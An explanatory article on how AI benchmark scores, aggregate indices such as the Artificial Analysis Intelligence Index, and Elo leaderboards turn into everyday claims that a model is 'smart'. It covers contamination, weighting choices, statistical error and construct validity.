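# How AI benchmark scores become everyday claims that a model is "smart"

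## What a benchmark score is, and the steps from a score to the word "smart"

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or errands on a computer. The word comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove to support a levelling rod and measured other heights against it, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues. Similarly, an AI benchmark score means little until someone compares it with other scores on the same benchmark.

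According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers adopted benchmarks to move from broad talk of artificial general intelligence to concrete, narrow problems. They now use benchmark scores to support that broad talk. Companies call a new model the smartest yet or put it at "PhD level", and journalists and users repeat the phrase. The phrase may well be true, but whether the score shows this depends on what people added in getting from the score to the phrase.

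### The parts of a benchmark result

A *scoring rule* defines what counts as success. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes every test in a set that the model never sees. Changing the rule can change the score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports several models' results on 48 very hard mathematics problems, the older model GPT-5 Pro scores 13% on a single run and 17% when a solution in either of two runs counts.

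A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by score. In 2024 the industry closely watched the one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. An *aggregate index* combines weighted scores from several benchmarks into one number. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes both scores and introduces Astra as the world's most intelligent model.

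A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, measures how efficiently people use their actions, and Astra beat it on 96% of levels. The *test setup*, or harness, is the software, instructions, tools and computing effort a model gets during the test. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, which changes two settings, and reported a score of 99.9%. Computing effort can be expensive, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on it to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark.

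Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 could reproduce the reference fix for one SWE-bench Verified task when given a short snippet of the task, and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do much the same from a task's identifier alone. *Saturation* is the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, as with Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. A benchmark can approach saturation quickly. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

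### From 180 right answers to "smarter than a scientist"

Suppose a company tests a new model, Model A, on 200 science questions. Model A, the test and all its figures are invented. The result then passes through six forms:

1. Graded answers: 180 right, 20 wrong.
2. A score: 90%.
3. A rank: first place, above a rival model on 88% and a group of scientists who averaged 70%.
4. A claim about a named ability: "Model A reasons about science at expert level."
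5. A claim about general intelligence: "Model A is more intelligent than human experts."
6. An everyday word: "Model A is smarter than a scientist."

A benchmark score is accurate only if the answers are marked correctly, and often they aren't. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models kept failing, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Many of the tests rejected working code because it didn't follow details the task never mentioned. Such errors make a model look worse than it is, so low scores need as much checking as high ones.

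The score summarizes Model A's results but omits which questions it got wrong. Treating 90% as a fair description of the model assumes that the questions deserve equal weight and that the 20 misses have no important pattern. If all 20 were in organic chemistry, a chemist would want to know. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives measurements that show what an average can hide. Researchers scored models on benchmark questions with and without irrelevant text added. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, scores on individual questions typically rose or fell by nearly seven percentage points, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the average score typically moved by less than one point.

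People also read a score of 90% as a forecast of how the model will do on further questions of the same kind. That forecast is reliable only if the 200 questions resemble a random draw from a larger pool and are new to the model. Even then, chance leaves a margin of error of about four points either way.

A rank also depends on how others scored. The rival's 88% is 176 right answers, so Model A's first place depends on a lead of four questions and on the assumption that both models had comparable setups. The comparison with the scientists needs more care. Suppose each scientist answered all 200 questions, across physics, chemistry and biology, without books. The 70% average could then include a chemist who got nearly everything right in chemistry but guessed at the biology. Model A beat the average of this group under these conditions, but it may or may not beat a chemist at chemistry.

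A claim that a model has a named ability goes beyond what anyone observed. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook), from a construct, an abstract quality such as "mathematical reasoning" that a tester can measure only through proxies. In their example, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. (Olympiad problems stay within school mathematics, so even this inference should be checked.) Inferring expert-level human reasoning is a much bigger leap, because they take that to include common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Their rule is that a claim needs more evidence the further it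 goes beyond what was measured. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is difficult to establish because a benchmark is unlike a ruler, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), since an abstract quality has no definite unit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that AI researchers mostly ignore the gap and report results as if score and capability were the same thing.

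Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more questions of the same kind can't close the gap. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. Each also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before some date and blue if first examined later. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, 180 right answers fit the hypothesis that a model reasons about science, but they also fit the hypotheses that it remembers textbooks well or has seen similar questions before. To tell these apart, a tester has to change the suspected condition, for example by writing new problems that no textbook covers.

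The claim that a model has general intelligence also covers every other subject, and there is no evidence about Model A's performance in those. A company with a broader set of tests has more evidence for the claim, though Reynolds points out that adding law, coding and spatial puzzles to a test widens what it covers without showing how well the result applies to anything else. The meaning of "general intelligence" is also unsettled. *Position* (2025), a paper on basing AI evaluation on a theory of capability, notes two meanings of artificial general intelligence: high performance across many different tasks, and the ability to gain skills and recombine them. A model could do well by one standard and poorly by the other.

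The last sentence in the list replaces a technical claim with an everyday one, and "human experts" with "a scientist". Scientists choose which questions are worth asking, design experiments and notice when a result looks wrong. Model A may be able to do all that, but the 200 questions didn't require it. The word "science" appears at both ends of the chain and makes them look closer than they are. Reynolds warns about shared words like this and about adding up separate findings. He argues that two well-supported inferences don't by themselves support an inference from the start of one to the end of the other. For example, a benchmark study might test a bare model on legal questions, while a law firm tries out a finished product with lawyers checking its work. Both studies can be sound, and you may still learn nothing about one from the other.

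None of this makes the final sentence false. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test too narrow to establish "reasoning" can still support a more limited claim. Here, the result supports the claim that Model A answers questions of this type correctly about nine times in ten.

### Why "smart" is hard to pin to a number

The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2012) remarks in *The Concept of intelligence* that everyone has a conception of intelligence and no one knows for certain what it is. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) describes earlier research in which laypeople rated how typical various behaviours are of an ideally intelligent person. Their ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability, and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world. Experts gave similar answers, though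 other cultures have quite different ideas. Sternberg favours the view that people call someone intelligent to the extent that the person resembles a prototype in their heads. A chatbot that writes fluent prose matches the verbal part of that prototype before anyone has tested it.

Professional definitions are broad too. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a 1994 statement by Gottfredson with 52 signatories, defines intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". The statement's wider claims remain contested. AI researchers also tend to define intelligence broadly. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in several fields. Of these, 86% chose generalization,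 meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, as part of what they mean by the word, and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. Only 29% called the AI systems of winter 2024–25 intelligent, and those systems were much weaker than today's. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them left just before the questions on what intelligence is.

Applied to a person, then, "smart" covers breadth, learning, judgement and reliability, and Model A's 90% is only weak evidence of each. The test covered one subject. It measured what the model could do on one occasion, not how quickly it learns something new, which ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure by counting actions in unfamiliar settings. Judgement includes knowing when not to answer, but a plain percentage score gives zero for both a confident wrong answer and an honest "I don't know". As for reliability, GPT-5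 Pro got the same score in its two FrontierMath runs, but with a fair amount of luck. It solved six problems in each run, but Epoch AI counted eight different problems in all, so the model solved only four both times.

People also use the word "smart" to predict. Someone who hears that a new colleague is smart will expect her to handle an unfamiliar spreadsheet and avoid mistakes in simple arithmetic. These guesses work fairly well for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Performance anthropomorphism* is predicting an AI's successes and failures using the assumptions about ability that we apply to people. A reader who hears "smarter than a scientist" may reasonably expect Model A to get easy things right, but the 200 questions don't establish that it will.

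### Who wants a short verdict

OpenAI's launch page for Astra has about forty rows of results under nine headings, with footnotes on prompts, settings and altered tests. Someone choosing between two subscriptions won't work through all that, and may lose little on ordinary office tasks by choosing the model with the better reputation. A company buying for thousands of staff has more at stake and can run its own trials, but it still needs a way to decide which models to try.

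The Markup reported in 2024 that companies publish scores to impress investors and fellow researchers as well as consumers. Journalists need to explain in a sentence why a release matters. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that popular benchmarks are hard to abandon, even when they are poor, because people want to compare a new model with older ones.

A benchmark score can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models have heavier duties. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, argues that reading too much into scores already distorts regulation, funding and deployment. It recommends asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

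Ordinary users are the least able to check claims that a model is "smart", and some of them ask models about their health. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that she wouldn't ask a language model a medical question, but might if someone presented its score on a medical licensing exam as its credentials.

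## How an overall AI ranking is calculated, and what a lead in it means

AI researchers have long summed up a system's performance in one number. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that researchers had reported only one kind of measure for 77% of them. Using one measure makes comparison quick, but it can be misleading. In one of their examples, 95% of the items in a test belong to class A, so a program that answers "class A" every time scores 95%.

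On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, an aggregate of benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anyone who wanted to call Opus 5.5 the smartest model that week could cite this result. What the one-point lead means depends on the scores that make up each total.

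### Nine tests, four areas

The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four areas, and each area has a quarter of the total weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights and the number of tasks. The last column shows the top model on each test at launch.

| Area | Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Tasks | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects with many files | 91 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
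| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows in business software | 657 | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long PDFs | 100 | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Jobs on a computer's command line | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research workflows | 70 | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
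| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems | 40 | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, with a penalty for guessing | 3,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 (48 points) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

To get a total, Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. For example, Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 contributes 6.9 points, and its 68% on HLE-Diamond contributes another 6.8. Six models lead at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 46 overall. A programmer who needs a model for the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests could reasonably pick Kimi over the index's top model.

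The nine scores also mean different things. On GDP.pdf a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every one of the criteria that experts wrote for it, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained on adding the test in September. There are 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 each. The best score, 33%, looks poor, but a model that met 92% of the criteria and missed the rest at random would also pass only about a third of the tasks. (Real misses probably cluster in the harder documents. If so, the model met fewer than 92%.)

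AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, which must be converted before they can go into an average. According to Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, the conversion subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%, and a 100-point Elo lead adds 0.75 points to the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight, although it isn't in the list of weights.

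AA-Omniscience has two parts, with accuracy counting for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for 5%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. With version 5's weights, an improvement of that size adds about two points to the index.

### The case for a single index

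Artificial Analysis accepts that the index has limits and "may not apply directly to every use case", but it is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models. Its website covers more than 700 models, and few buyers could compare even ten of them test by test.

A further argument is that Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. Companies that report their own scores may use different setups, as OpenAI did when it ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness. Artificial Analysis runs every company's model on FrontierCode 2.0 and CritPt with one harness of its own. It also tries to stop companies from training for the test. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight, up from 40% in early September and 20% before that. It also publishes the weights, so anyone who disagrees with them can calculate a different total.

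These are advantages over a page of scores that a company has picked. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and reviewers have found many in public tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which HLE-Diamond is based on. Artificial Analysis also needs some cooperation from the companies it ranks. It worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 5 before release, according to The Decoder. The index consists mainly of English text tasks, so it is a weak guide for someone who works in Portuguese.

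### How different weights reverse the lead

The choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Suppose another company builds the same index but drops HLE-Diamond and gives its 10% to CritPt. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond, while Astra beat Opus 5.5 by 72% to 61% on CritPt. The change moves the comparison towards Astra by

0.10 × (72 − 61) + 0.10 × (68 − 64) = 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 points.

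Opus 5.5's one-point lead becomes a half-point lead for Astra, although neither model has answered a single question differently.

These weights are defensible. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. The two models tie at 78% on the reasoning half, so Opus 5.5's lead on the benchmark comes entirely from the knowledge half, where it scores 58% to Astra's 50%. Someone who thinks being smart depends more on reasoning than on remembering might well prefer the physics problems. A software company might move ten points of weight from Terminal-Bench-Science to FrontierCode 2.0, which would add 0.8 points to Opus 5.5's overall lead.

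The example is approximate. Artificial Analysis rounds its totals, so the true gap between 58 and 57 could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. If the gap was 1.8 points, Opus 5.5 would still lead under the new weights. Also, Astra's 72% on CritPt came from a run at "high" effort, while its total of 57 is for "max" effort. If Opus 5.5 led by exactly one point, the new weights would put Astra ahead only if it scored above 67% on CritPt at max effort.

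Changing how the tests are weighted is much less likely to reverse a large gap. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. The best one already released in October scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Moving ten points of a test's weight in the ranking to another test can't close that gap, because it would shift the comparison by only 20 points even if one model beat the other 100% to 0% on the first test and lost 0% to 100% on the second.

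New models soon changed the order at the top. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Opus 5.5. By then Opus 5.5 had 59 points and the original GPT-6 Astra still had 57, so the reweighting above no longer reverses their order.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but did no better on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents. Its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September on a slightly older set of questions. A customer who uses the model to look up facts might not notice an improvement.

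### How a new version changes the message

A model's rank can also change because the tests change. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, according to OpenAI's launch page. Within a week, Artificial Analysis released versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the index, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed both models at 53. Eight weeks after the first comparison, Astra ranked second on version 5 and Fable 5.1 ranked lower.

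Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records that version 4.3 replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and added a newer Terminal-Bench. Astra did well on several of the new tests. It scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1, and had the top score at the time on AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis wanted harder, more realistic tests that companies would find hard to game, and the later ranking may well be better. But someone who remembered Astra's earlier score of 61 and then saw 53 could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

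Version 5 had a similar effect on open-weight models. The best of them trailed the overall leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. Two tests account for nearly seven of the 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond to Opus 5.5's 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science to Opus 5.5's 59%. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, and HLE-Diamond had replaced an older version of the exam. A journalist could have written "nearly level" before the change and "far behind" after it. The harder tests may have revealed a real gap that the easier ones didn't, but the totals alone can't show whether they did. Counting Kimi as an open-weight model was also a choice, since Moonshot hadn't yet released the model's weights.

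The size of a lead also depends on which questions a test counts. The full CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. This is reasonable because those questions don't help distinguish strong models, but it also makes the differences between models look bigger. If Astra and Opus 5.5 both got all 30 right, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%, a gap of six points instead of 11.

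Even a change in marking can move a total by more than the lead in question. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had 61 points at its launch. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that mark some of the answers and updated one of the tests, after which Opus 5 had 63. Other models also gained points, so the order stayed largely the same.

### Effort settings and cost

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model, scores one point higher at maximum effort than Opus 5.5 does at low effort.

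The effort setting can also change which model scores higher. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 43 at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by eight points when both run at low effort but trails by one at maximum. Each company chooses its own labels, so "low" at OpenAI needn't mean the same amount of work as "low" at Anthropic.

Running a model at higher effort costs more. Artificial Analysis calculates an average cost per task, using the same weights as the index, and for Opus 5.5 it rises from $0.98 at low effort to $10.04 at maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort for $1.27, so a company with thousands of routine tasks would probably do better with Sol despite its lower rank. For the November leader, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65, a cost of $26.54 per task and an average time of 44 minutes. That price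 may be reasonable for a single very hard problem. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), considered the model worthwhile only at high effort.

A model's score in the ranking sometimes includes answers from another model. Anthropic's safeguards blocked certain prompts to Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series. Testers could either count a blocked prompt as a failure or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 being used on roughly 8% of the index's tasks. Including its answers is a fair way to test what customers get, but it makes Fable 5's own performance harder to isolate.

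### How far chance can move a score

Any set of questions is only a sample of the questions that testers could have asked. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically be from the model's success rate over a large pool of similar questions. For Astra's 72% on the 40 CritPt questions, it is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 86%.

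Artificial Analysis runs each CritPt question five times, which reduces some of the luck in single attempts but not the luck in which 40 questions the test contains. If a model always solves or always fails a given question, the repeats make no difference and the standard error stays at 7 points. If every question is equally hard and the attempts are independent, it falls to about 3 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

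Some small tests have large weights. The 110 science tasks count for as much as the 4,000 general questions. Opus 5.5's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of up to 6 points, which becomes up to 0.9 points in the total. Its results on CritPt and FrontierCode 2.0 contribute at most 0.8 and 0.7 points of error, while HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, contributes only 0.1. Together these four tests give Opus 5.5's total a standard error of between 0.7 and 1.3 points, depending on how much repeated runs reduce the error, which is about the size of its one-point lead in October.

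That doesn't quite show that the lead was luck, because the two models answered the same questions. If a set of questions is unusually hard, both scores will probably drop, and the gap between them may hardly change. Testers therefore need a paired comparison, which looks at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose Model A answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and its rival answers 176, for scores of 90% and 88%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of about 3 points for the difference, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question gives a paired standard error, which depends on how many questions only one of them solved. If Model A solved everything its rival solved plus four more questions, the paired standard error is only 1 point. Equally good models would each have an even chance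 on those four questions, so Model A would win all four one time in 16. If Model A alone solved 14 questions and its rival alone solved ten, the paired standard error is 2.4 points, and equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to Model A about 27% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each question to tell them apart.

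The same goes for CritPt. If the two scores are treated as separate samples of 40 questions, Astra's 72% and Opus 5.5's 61% differ by 11 points, with a standard error of up to 10. The standard error is probably smaller when the models are compared question by question, since strong models often fail the same problems. More questions would reduce this kind of error, but they wouldn't correct a faulty answer key or remove leaked questions from a model's training data.

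### Rankings from head-to-head votes

Some rankings have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. To turn many such votes into a ranking, leaderboards use Elo ratings or a close relative. The physicist Arpad Elo designed them for chess. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the formula gives A's expected share of wins as

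*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A 50-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.125</sup>), or about 57%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. In the chess version, the winner of each game then takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. With a maximum of 20 points at stake, a favourite with a 57% chance gains 8.6 points by winning and loses 11.4 by losing. Leaderboards that already have many votes often fit all the ratings at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

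Elo ratings are large numbers, which makes a lead look more decisive than it is. In AA-3D, a separate Artificial Analysis test, people judge interactive 3D scenes that models have built. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November with 1318, and Fable 5.2 had 1271. With that 47-point gap, people can be expected to prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. Someone who tried both models on one scene could easily prefer Fable's and think the leaderboard was wrong.

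Chance affects these ratings too. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% range of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These ranges don't overlap, so Fable's lead is probably real. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 29 points, but their ranges overlapped. If that lead is accurate, Fable 5.1 would win 54% of its comparisons with Opus 5.

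An Elo rating also depends on the other models in the comparison, so it can shift when new ones join. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase ratings it uses in the index, even though the published ratings may change later. The formula places all models on a single scale. If people prefer one model for code and another for poems, the ranking will depend on how many voters asked for poems. The ranking can also depend on which versions of a model a company chooses to submit.

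Voters choose the answer they like better. Their votes can be a good guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using, and for a poem or a 3D scene, that preference may be most of what matters. But a voter who doesn't know the answer to a tax law question can only go by how clear, thorough and confident each reply seems. AA-Briefcase, which doesn't use public votes, rates analysis and presentation separately, and the two ratings can differ. In September, GPT-6 Astra's overall rating was about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Sol, the model with the 92% hallucination rate, still had the highest presentation rating of any model.

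## Reviews and audits of whether benchmarks test what their names say

A model could lead on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond by far more than chance would explain and still not be the better reasoner, because the label "reasoning" is based only on what the test's makers think the questions require. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of people, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods for dealing with it.

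### The parts of construct validity

Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability in its name. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Imagine a test called "Reading Comprehension" that consists of 500 short encyclopedia passages, each with a multiple-choice question.

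A test has *face validity* if it looks right at first sight. This one does, since it has a passage to read and a question about it. Face validity is weak evidence that a test measures what its name says, but people who see only the name and a sample question have nothing else to go on.

*Content validity* means that a benchmark's questions cover all the important parts of the ability being tested. Reading, for example, includes following a long argument and noticing when a writer is joking, but encyclopedia passages give little opportunity to test either. Content validity also depends on the choice of topics. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places.

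*Convergent validity* means models that do well on this test also do well on other reading tests. If ten models rank in a quite different order on a reading test that uses newspaper articles, at least one of the two tests is partly measuring something other than reading.

A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores correlate less closely with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. One way to check a reading comprehension test is to remove the passages and ask only the questions. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. A model that still gets 75% is answering largely from what it already knows, so the test partly measures general knowledge.

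*Criterion validity* means that a benchmark's scores agree with an outside standard. For example, an insurance company could give several models 200 of its claims files and have its staff check the answers. If the models with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes on the files, the company has a good reason to use the benchmark when choosing a model.

How much each kind matters depends on the claim. The insurer could ignore the result with the deleted passages as long as the scores still predicted mistakes in its files, but a journalist would need to consider it before writing that a model understands what it reads.

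### Mitchell's answer to a headline

In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran a news story headlined "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". It covered that year's AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, and listed reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics among the tasks at which AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), adding the word "Really?" to the headline. She accepted that AI systems had reached or passed the human scores on the benchmarks, but objected that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability.

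She gives four reasons why such a score can mislead. The first is contamination. The second is that the model may be relying on patterns from many similar questions it has seen instead of reasoning more generally. The third is shortcuts, which are accidental clues in the test. For example, a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs was using the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

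The fourth reason is that a model's score may not predict real-world performance the way a person's score does. Someone who can answer questions about a difficult article can probably also follow a letter from the tax office, so an employer can learn a good deal about a person from a short reading test. Researchers have to find out whether the employer can learn as much about a model from the same test.

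Mitchell calls names such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning" a form of "wishful mnemonic", because they describe what the makers of a dataset hope it tests. The phrase comes from a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then assumed that the program understood something. He suggested that they call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. His remedy also works for datasets. Fewer people would have read a story headlined "AI now beats humans on test G0034", but the headline would have been accurate.

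Mitchell showed that the scores couldn't establish the headline, but not that the headline was false. In mathematics, later progress has made the question out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress that researchers made with AI's help on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. That is far beyond a school competition, and the evidence for it comes from outside any benchmark.

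The same paper supports Mitchell's call for tests that vary their questions. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly. Much of that drop is expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each prompt would get all four right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to someone who needs the model to be right every time. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so "fails at easy tasks" would be too broad a summary.

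### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Mitchell argued from examples, whereas Bean and colleagues surveyed 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most published between 2020 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which narrowed the set to 2,189. A small AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out the articles that were clearly off the subject, and 29 experts then read the remaining 522 to select the final 445.

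For each article, a reviewer answered a set of questions about how the researchers had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims. The table lists the team's eight recommendations beside the related findings. The last column applies each recommendation to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues chose as a worked example.

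| Recommendation | Across the 445 benchmarks | In GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | 21.8% gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested | Clear: reasoning, tested with basic arithmetic problems |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% asked for structured answer formats, which can cause failures of their own | Also tests reading and calculation |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% used some | Varied problems, but no reworded versions |
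| Admit the limits of reused material | 42.6% took data from existing benchmarks | All problems new |
| Prepare for contamination | No overall figure | No problems held back |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16% gave margins of error or statistical tests | Several runs, with their spread |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | None |
| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% offered some evidence | Compares itself with older sets, but doesn't discuss how mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

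The first row means that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. "Reasoning" was the most common subject, at 18.5%, and two well-made tests of it could disagree. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used exam questions, which can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large ones.

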